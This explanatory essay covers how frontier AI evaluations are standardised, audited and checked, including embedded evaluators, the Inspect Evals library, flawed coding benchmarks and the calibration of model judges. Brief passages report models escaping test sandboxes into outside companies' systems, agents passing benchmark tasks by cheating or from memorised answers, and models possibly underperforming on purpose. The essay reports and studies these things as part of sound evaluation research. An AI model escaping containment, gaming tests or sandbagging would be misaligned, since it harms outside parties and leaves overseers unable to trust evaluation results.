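In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards to let the other run its tests.

Each company used its own tests, so the exercise gave them access to each other's models more than to each other's methods. OpenAI warned against treating the results as like-for-like comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which result is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and the companies may disagree about that.

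Government institutes have gone further by running the same tests together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The institutes' network published a similar exercise on AI agents in July 2025. These exercises are better for passing on methods because each team can ask the others why their scores differ, which is the closest evaluators have come to having a sign of failure like the one the laser builders had.

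People also take standards with them when they change jobs. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. They presumably brought some of their former employers' habits, but we can't tell which ones from their career histories. To find out, someone would have to ask people at both organisations where they learned each practice, as Collins did. A cooling-off period between jobs is meant to protect independence, but it has the drawback of slowing this transfer.

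### Why organisations become alike

In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble each other.

- **Coercion** comes from governments and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. The EU puts this pressure on developers by making them evaluate their riskiest models.
- **Imitation** is common when organisations are unsure what to do, so they copy one that seems successful or respectable. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, although nobody had agreed how such an arrangement should work.
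- **Professional norms** spread among people who have similar training and belong to the same networks. Kirgis and colleagues, who argued that evaluators must read transcripts, came from several organisations, and some of them could take that norm back to their own employers.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can become more alike without becoming better at their work. When five developers use the same method, their agreement is good evidence for the method if each tested it against alternatives, but much weaker evidence if four copied the fifth.

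### One contractor, two failures

Sharing a supplier can also spread mistakes. In 2026, AI models from both Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI.

Before a test of hacking ability begins, someone has to confirm that the model cannot reach anyone who has not agreed to take part. In both cases, a test went ahead even though the model was not adequately isolated. Hiring a specialist contractor can make this mistake more likely if the developer and the contractor each assume the other has checked the isolation. If two developers hire the same contractor, their precautions may also be less independent than they appear, because both rely on the same people and set-up.

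Two incidents are not enough to show that the contractor was the common cause. Models were also getting out of test environments elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that Anthropic's models got out of environments that were supposed to be sealed off and into the real systems of outside organisations.

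A shared contractor could also help after an accident, because it can fix the problem for all its clients at once. But the clients also need to check their own side of the arrangement, which they can do only if they hear about the accident. Contracts between developers and testers should therefore let the tester warn its other clients promptly, even if it has to withhold the name of the company involved.

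### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes replacing today's varied arrangements with formal audits. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. They would look at the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally, because a model can do harm without being released.

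The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, and they rely more on what the company tells them than they do at the higher levels, where they examine more of the company.

AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company more broadly. The researchers do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

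These levels would help readers interpret an audit. An independent auditor's finding of no serious problems means much less if the auditor saw only documents that the company selected. The researchers also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold and to withdraw them automatically when those conditions change.

But two auditors could both work at AAL-2 and still run very different tests, because the proposal calls for a standard process and lets auditors choose their own methods. Audits would become more uniform in depth than in the tests they use.

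Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work or influence if companies adopted the plan. This is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, but these contributors have more experience than most people of what outsiders can realistically check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI on 12 September.

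Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. In their open letter, the evaluators had opposed such ties.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

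Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings. It can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the middle tier can also publish without approval, but they get less access. Those on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

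OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows how they differ from METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with limited access |
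| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, to help find and fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most directly relevant to evaluation standards, because Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. They could not judge this nearly as well from the reports alone.

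Critics objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

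This restriction could make it much harder for evaluators to learn what the documents leave out. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Evaluators can ask to speak to someone who is not on the list, but they first have to know that the person has something useful to tell them. Collins's visitors had the same problem when scientists answered their questions but volunteered nothing more.

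OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but agreed that the pilots fell short of employee-like access.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators even where the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals give their former colleagues a reason to be careful about such communication.

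The pilots have not yet shown whether embedding improves evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This protection should let readers tell whether a finding of no problems reflects a thorough search or restricted access.

### Uniform standards and paying clients

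If the same few auditors worked for every developer, they could apply the same standards everywhere. They would see good practice at one company and notice when it was missing at another. METR is the obvious candidate, because it has staff working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

But auditors can make standards uniform only if companies give them similar access. METR's access at Anthropic covers much of what an employee could see, while at OpenAI it has two defined assessments. Even if its staff apply the same standards at both companies, they may be able to check a claim at one but not the other.

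An audit firm paid by the developers it audits has a financial reason to be lenient. If four clients each provide a quarter of its income, it would lose 25% of its revenue if it failed one client's model and lost the contract. With 50 equal clients, it would lose only 2%. There are few frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will always depend heavily on each one. If several firms compete for this work, they may all move towards whatever standard their clients will accept, which would make their standards uniform but too lenient.

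An experiment in another industry suggests that this is a serious risk. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Auditing AI systems also involves more difficult judgements than deciding whether a pollution reading is too high.

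Nonprofit evaluators can avoid some of this pressure by raising their own money, and Anthropic has discussed pilots funded this way. They still depend on developers for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

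Such ties can make an auditor less willing to criticise a friend, but they may also help evaluators learn. In Collins's study, 11 of the 12 links between laboratories involved earlier contact or acquaintance, and one began because a scientist had been best man at a colleague's wedding. A rule that excluded everyone with friends in the industry would make auditors more independent, but it might leave them knowing much less about how the tests work.

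*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If the body also assigned auditors to developers and paid them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, no developer could choose a lenient auditor or threaten to stop paying a strict one. The auditors could still spend months inside a company learning from its staff. But the body would need people who could recognise a poor evaluation, and many of them already work for the developers or the auditors.

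## What automated checks can enforce

Few people can recognise a poor evaluation, so it would help if software could apply some of the standards. Inspect Evals, the public collection of evaluations for the Inspect software, is a well-documented attempt at this. Its maintainers wrote down their quality rules and used programs and AI agents to apply many of them. In May 2026 they stopped requiring new evaluations to meet most of these rules.

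UK AISI wanted the library to replace organisations' own versions of benchmarks, which duplicated work and got little peer review. Arcadia Impact, which manages the library, lists UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND among the library's users in its funding request, *Inspect Evals*. A mistake in the library could therefore affect several organisations' tests at once, a risk the maintainers acknowledge in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025).

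### Rules for programs, AI agents and people

Before May 2026, the library's rules fell into three groups, depending on who could check them:

| Who checks | Examples |
|---|---|
| A program | The code has the standard format, functions receive the right type of data, unit tests pass, and the dataset has a fixed version |
| An AI agent that reads the code | The evaluation has the unit tests it needs, the code credits any source it copies, and the documentation matches the code |
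| A person | The results match published ones, the tools work, and the evaluation is good enough to accept |

A program can apply the first group of rules because each can be checked with a yes-or-no test that doesn't depend on what the evaluation is for. For example, a type checker reports when a function that expects a number receives text. A unit test runs a small piece of code on an example with a known answer. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends ignoring stray spaces when comparing answers, so a unit test could give the scorer a correct answer followed by a space and confirm that the scorer accepts it.

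The same document tells contributors to "pin" each dataset by naming its exact version. Otherwise, the dataset's owner could change 20 of its 100 questions, and a model's score might change even though nobody had changed the model or the evaluation's code. Pinning prevents this, but it also preserves any wrong answers in the dataset.

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* assigns AI agents the checks that involve reading code and comparing it with the library's conventions, but not running the evaluation. To check attribution, an agent looks for comments such as "adapted from" and for code that closely resembles a known implementation, then checks that the library credits the source. A simple program could search for such comments, but it would struggle to recognise copied code without one.

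In Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for these agents, the maintainers tell an agent repairing an evaluation to rate its confidence on each checklist item. If its confidence is high, it makes any necessary change and ticks the item. If medium, it does its best and records its doubts in a separate file. If low, it leaves the item alone. This stops some guesses from looking like passes. But the rating covers only whether the agent understands what the item requires, so a confident agent can still get the answer wrong.

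One of the checks left to people can be only partly automated. In 2025, contributors ran leading models on part of each new evaluation and confirmed that the scores were within 5% of those from the original version. A program can apply the 5% rule, but someone still has to work out whether a larger gap comes from chance, an unpublished setting or a bug. Abbas and colleagues report that larger gaps were fairly common, because the original researchers had often not published settings such as the temperature. Chance alone could also produce a gap, because contributors often tested only a random sample of the questions to save money.

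Finally, a maintainer read the code and decided whether to accept the evaluation. The maintainers encourage contributors to use AI agents, but require a person to review and test any code an agent writes.

### How an agent reviews validity

New evaluations also needed a report on their validity, and the maintainers recommended having an AI agent help to write it. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review* contains the agent's instructions. The agent reads the code, data and documentation without changing anything, and starts by comparing the evaluation's claims with its code. If the documentation lists a well-known dataset as the source of the questions, for example, the code should load them from there. An evaluation with an invented source should generally get the lowest overall rating, however well the rest of it works.

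The agent then checks whether the evaluation's name matches what it measures. An evaluation called "Compassion" that tests only concern for animals in travel scenarios needs a narrower name. One called "Critical Infrastructure Hacking" exaggerates the danger it measures if it contains only basic capture-the-flag puzzles. An evaluation of "power seeking" is also misnamed if it only asks models whether they would seek power and gives them no chance to do so.

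The agent checks whether a model could both succeed and fail at each task in the dataset. A model can't succeed at sending an email if it has no email tool, and it can't fail a test of whether it avoids sending Bitcoin if it has no way to send any. A more subtle problem arises when a safety test prompts a model to reveal a password that doesn't exist. A model that complies can only make one up, so the scorer measures only whether the model appears to leak secrets.

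The last part of the review concerns scoring. Running a model's code on tests measures the outcome directly, whereas checking only that the code compiles is a weak substitute. Searching for specific words is usually a poor way to detect a refusal, but it works well for finding the hidden string in a capture-the-flag puzzle. The agent rates the severity of each problem it finds and gives the evaluation one of four overall ratings, from "Valid" to "Significant Validity Issues".

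An agent that only reads code can't find faults such as the invented developer's crashed login server. The library has a separate procedure for these, which uses Inspect Scout to search transcripts for external failures, refusals, badly formatted answers and successes achieved by cheating. This is faster than reading transcripts by hand, but the maintainers warn that it may miss subtle problems.

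The instructions for the validity review describe its steps as "guidelines, not a rigid checklist", and tell the agent to investigate anything that "feels off". The maintainers have automated the review without turning the standard into a fixed rule. The result depends on the reviewing model's judgement, so a new version of that model could produce a different result for the same evaluation.

### Why the library stopped enforcing its rules

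On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep their evaluations in their own repositories, and the library lists them in a register that points to a fixed version of each. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the old best practices and the checklist for agents as "no longer enforced here, but useful as a self-review tool". The library still hosts the roughly 120 evaluations it had already accepted, and changes to them still go through automated tests and human review.

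Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to two conflicts. One was between stability and ease of use. Evaluations need the software they rely on to stay the same, but a single package is hard to install if its evaluations need different versions of the same program.

The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. The maintainers knew of no easy way to guarantee an evaluation's quality without thorough checks, but requiring them for every submission created "unreasonable amounts of friction". They now publish the results of most checks for users to consider, instead of using them to block submissions.

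A shortage of staff probably contributed too. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact had asked for enough money for the equivalent of three full-time staff and expected enough for 1.2. It estimated it had about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to respond promptly to contributors. A funding request is likely to stress such shortages, and donors did provide the $50,000 it asked for. But the request also reports that users at government institutes were repeating quality checks themselves because they did not trust the library's versions, so written rules and reviewers had not been enough.

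The Inspect Evals guide to the register describes the checks that can still block a submission. A program checks that the entry has the required fields, links to a public repository, names an exact version and doesn't duplicate an existing entry. Claude then reads the code to check that the evaluation exists, has a dataset and a scorer, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Nobody can override the program, but a maintainer can override Claude, and contributors can appeal. The maintainers evidently expect Claude, but not the program, to make mistakes sometimes.

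None of these checks establishes that a model could both succeed and fail at each task, or that the scorer measures the right thing. An evaluation with a wrong answer key could therefore get into the register. The maintainers are considering showing users a single quality score for each evaluation, which could mislead them if it counted every check equally. An evaluation that passed 19 checks of its code and documentation and failed one on scoring would get 95%, even if the scoring fault made its results worthless.

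The new arrangement is reasonable for a library with few staff and many contributors. But it gives more of the work to users, who were already repeating each other's checks.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI withdrew

SWE-bench is a benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects on GitHub. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model can't see. This grading is automatic, and the same code gets the same verdict almost every time. The verdict can still be wrong, because people wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work.

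In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to report progress. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

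OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description included a single repair, but its tests checked three.

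These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faults may explain part of the slowdown. But models had also solved some problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its reasoning showed it had memorised the name of a required setting from the software's release notes.

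To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. One model judge rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. People then read the strongest examples. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some tasks. Automation suited this work because a person would have needed a very long time to question three models about 500 tasks.

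OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, mainly because the same search had found less contamination there. The Center for AI Safety also adopted it for its public dashboard, as announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" after Epoch's own review, so the case against it does not rest only on the judgement of OpenAI, which has a stake in how its models are tested.

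OpenAI audited the replacement in July, after the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how AI agents and people divided the work. An automated filter first read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks went through two parallel reviews.

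In one review, AI agents could open each task's code and run its tests, so they could check whether the surrounding code clarified a vague instruction, as it might for a programmer working on the project. The agents examined each task several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other review, five trained software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the official solution before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

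| | AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that accept incomplete solutions | 4.1% | 9.4% |

From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and they more often found several faults in the same task. When the agents' review assigned a fault to a category, the engineers' judgement overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The two reviews therefore agreed more about whether tasks were broken than about why, which a maintainer needs to know to repair them.

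The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in some of the 445 unflagged tasks, which would also have helped estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed. Without that test, the true share of broken tasks could be above or below 30%.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some of these may have had tests that accept incomplete solutions, and the model may have guessed or remembered what other tasks required. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

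Both kinds of fault matter for safety decisions because OpenAI uses coding results when it applies its Preparedness Framework. Tests that accept incomplete work make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct work could keep a dangerous model below a threshold. OpenAI's advice in February also shows that a benchmark that passes one check may still fail another. SWE-bench Pro had done well on contamination, but this didn't show that its tests were fair.

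### AI audits and their false alarms

Terminal-Bench 2 tests how well AI agents do tasks on a computer's command line. Its creators spent an average of three hours reviewing each task by hand and had an AI agent try to cheat on them. An independent audit then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how thoroughly the tests covered each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. The auditor checked these by hand, confirmed faults in ten, judged two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to decide about the other three.

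In one of the faulty tasks, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website by merging them from an old version. The agent could pass by copying the finished files from a folder it could open, because the tests checked only the contents of the final files. In one of the false alarms, Claude objected that the tests accepted answers that were only 90% correct, although the task's instructions set that threshold.

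*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit with a better way to measure what an AI auditor misses. It compared the auditor's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to repair. The auditor, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read records of earlier attempts, fully identified 14 of the faults, partly identified three and missed four.

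The auditor also reported problems that were not on the maintainers' list. The researchers checked 11 of these by hand and found eight right, one partly right and two wrong.

Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was highest for safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%, and lowest for mathematics, at 13.2%. Safety benchmarks often need model judges or detailed scoring guides, which can go wrong in more ways than checking a numerical answer. These figures include false alarms. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly right. That sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence for the safety figure.

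Most of these audits looked only at the tasks' files. On a smaller group of benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also let the auditor read records of models' attempts. Auditing the files alone had caught, on average, only 53% of the major faults that the auditor reported when it also had the records. This seriously limits checks in which an agent only reads code.

AI auditors can find faults that experts overlook, partly because experts forget how much they are assuming. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 faults that an AI auditor found in a benchmark of scientific data analysis, which had already been through several rounds of expert review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task required the model to use a certain data file, but the official solution used a different one. Another required a list of chemical formulas in a standard notation, but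 the scorer checked for the drugs' names. The task writers already knew what they meant, while the auditor had only the files and could compare them line by line.

These audits are also cheap. Tu and colleagues audited 50 complicated biology tasks for less than $15. They still want experts to check each finding, because the auditor's confidence ratings are not reliable probabilities. That review may well cost far more than the audit.

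A clean audit is useful evidence that a task is sound, but far from a guarantee. As a rough example, suppose 25 of 100 tasks are broken, and the auditor finds 17 of them and misses eight, about the rate at which it fully identified the faults in Terminal-Bench 2. Suppose it also wrongly flags six of the 75 sound tasks. It then clears 77 tasks, of which eight are broken, so a clean result lowers the chance that a task is broken from 25% to about 10%.

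This covers only the kinds of fault the auditor looks for. Automated checks can enforce the form of an evaluation and find many of its defects, but passing them is not evidence that the evaluation is valid. The invented developer's test range could have clean code, clear instructions and an accurate scorer, and still reveal little about attacks on defended networks.

### Calibrating a model judge

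A model judge can also be consistent but wrong. Inspect Evals warns that a judge may not grade by the same criteria as human experts, and recommends collecting 50 to 100 trusted labels (grades from people or from a stronger judge) before using the judge to compare AI systems. In a step called calibration, the evaluator uses these labels to learn how the judge's grades relate to the trusted ones, then corrects the judge's results.

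Suppose the invented developer has a judge grade 2,000 transcripts and applies its usual threshold of 20%. The judge flags 15%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.016$$

so the developer reports a range of 13.4% to 16.6%, safely below the threshold. But this margin covers only the luck of which transcripts happened to be in the sample. It assumes that every grade is right. If the judge regularly misses one type of dangerous answer, grading 200,000 transcripts would shrink the margin to about 0.2 percentage points around the same wrong figure.

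To calibrate the judge, experts grade 50 transcripts chosen at random from those it flagged and 50 from those it cleared, without seeing its verdicts. They find that 45 of the flagged transcripts (90%) are dangerous, along with five of the cleared ones (10%). If $f$ is the share that the judge flagged, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of flagged and cleared transcripts that the experts consider dangerous, the corrected estimate is

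$$fa + (1-f)b = 0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.22$$

The model is now above the threshold. Most of the change comes from the cleared transcripts, which are so numerous that even a 10% error rate adds 8.5 percentage points. An evaluator who checked only the transcripts the judge flagged would have missed this and lowered the estimate to 13.5%.

The new estimate is less misleading but much less precise. With so few expert labels, the 95% range is roughly 15% to 29%, so the developer can't be sure which side of the 20% threshold the model is on. Inspect Evals advises collecting more labels when the range is too wide to settle the question. If the experts graded 400 of the cleared transcripts instead of 50 and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to about 19% to 25%, which still includes the threshold. The extra grading would take them 175 hours at half an hour per transcript.

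Many judges give numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. For these, the library offers a program that uses isotonic calibration, which fits a curve from the judge's scores to the trusted ones. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall. If the judge gives 8 out of 10 to answers that experts typically rate 6, the curve lowers the 8 to about 6. It can't help much if the judge ranks answers in the wrong order, because a curve that never falls can't reverse their order.

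Calibration also needs new labels when the outputs change, because a judge that misses 10% of one model's dangerous transcripts may miss 30% of another's. If the experts' criteria have drifted, calibration will pass the drift on to the judge.

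## Standards that resist being turned into tests

Experts who label transcripts for a model judge need their own standards. Four of these are especially hard to automate, though software can check part of each: the test should match the real danger, the elicitation should be sufficient, the conclusion should follow from the result, and the evaluator should be independent.

### Whether the test matches the danger

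One partial check is to compare a test's results with those of other tests meant to measure the same thing. Two tests of bias, for example, should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Rankings from benchmarks with the same safety label were often only weakly related. Rankings by accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, were closer to those from tests of reasoning than to those from other tests of bias.

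This check can flag a suspicious benchmark but can't show which of two conflicting benchmarks is wrong. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated well enough to serve as a reference, and that two tests of bias may measure different but legitimate things. Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, since ten cyber ranges that all lack defenders might rank models in nearly the same order. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

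*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. A program could easily detect this by counting the exchanges. The same review found that scoring schemes rarely specify what real-world quantity a score represents. That is much harder to fix, because evaluators would have to compare scores with actual harm. They have no such data for catastrophic attacks, so they have to argue from smaller incidents and from what experts know about how attacks work.

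### Whether the elicitation was sufficient

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change they make during elicitation, why they made it and how it affected the results. A program could confirm that this record exists and that no item used for tuning appears in the final test. It could also check that the model rarely refused and that the last increase in the token budget did not raise its score.

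Even a complete record covers only what the evaluators tried. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing how the harness handled the model's memory, and checking the number of attempts would not have suggested that change. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds that models may deliberately underperform. It recommends that developers present their results this way and publish the elicitation conditions, and that outsiders get the resources to try further methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes a little further, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing set-up if it omits how they were elicited.

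How much elicitation is enough also depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks for justifying its elicitation. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but offered no evidence that these would match what likely attackers would do. A program that searched for the names of recognised techniques might have given it full marks. To do better, the program would need an estimate of the time, money and skill an attacker would use, which a person would have to supply and defend.

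### Whether the conclusion follows from the result

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) divide an inference from a test score into data, a claim and a warrant, which is the reason the data support the claim. They apply this to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The data are the requests each model refused, the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant is that a single tendency to refuse explains the responses.

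They tested the warrant on 81 models. If a single tendency explains everything, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ should be roughly

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is how hard the item is to pass, and $a_j$ is how strongly the result depends on the tendency. The researchers fitted this formula to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. Their published figures imply that it gave the actual outcomes a typical (geometric average) probability of 63%. A version with an extra term for each item reached 72%. A version with three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reached 77%.

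This matters because 100 of the 400 requests concern copyright. A model that fails all 100 and refuses the rest scores 75%. So does a model that fails none of them but complies with a third of the other 300, which include requests about cybercrime and chemical weapons. Someone deciding whether to release either model would want to know which kinds of request it failed.

Software can run this analysis once someone has chosen the claim. It can also compare a final report with a preregistration, a plan the evaluators wrote before they had any results. But the plan may be flawed. The invented developer could state in advance that no takeovers in ten attempts would show its model to be harmless. The report could then follow that plan perfectly, and its conclusion would still be wrong because the test network had no defenders.

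### Whether the evaluator was independent

A form can list an evaluator's owners, clients, sources of income and contract terms, and a program can check for forbidden ties. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. A public register could easily record both relationships, but it could not show whether an evaluator in this position had avoided an awkward question because it hoped to be invited back.

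Having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests would catch false results, as rechecking pollution readings did in Gujarat. But an evaluator who wants to please a developer can do so without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test or describing an alarming result in mild language. To detect this, reviewers need to know which other tests were possible and how worried a reasonable person would be by the result.

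### What the governments' guide leaves out

The July guide from the International Network does not cover tests of AI agents, of safeguards or of a model's propensity to behave in certain ways. It also excludes human uplift trials, assessments that need an expert, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results. The guide would help with only part of the invented developer's work, because the network attack involves an agent and the developer's decision depends on how staff interpret two takeovers.

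These omissions are weak evidence that such standards can't be written down. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover the other kinds later. It also says that many of its practices apply to agents, and it recommends other documents for the rest.

Some of the guide's existing advice, such as justifying a benchmark's relevance and discussing its limitations, would also be hard to check automatically. A program could confirm that a report contains a section headed "Limitations", but someone would have to read the section to find out whether it mentions the important ones.

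### Code that passes its tests

Software development allows a direct comparison between automatic scoring and human review. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none good enough to add to the project without changes.

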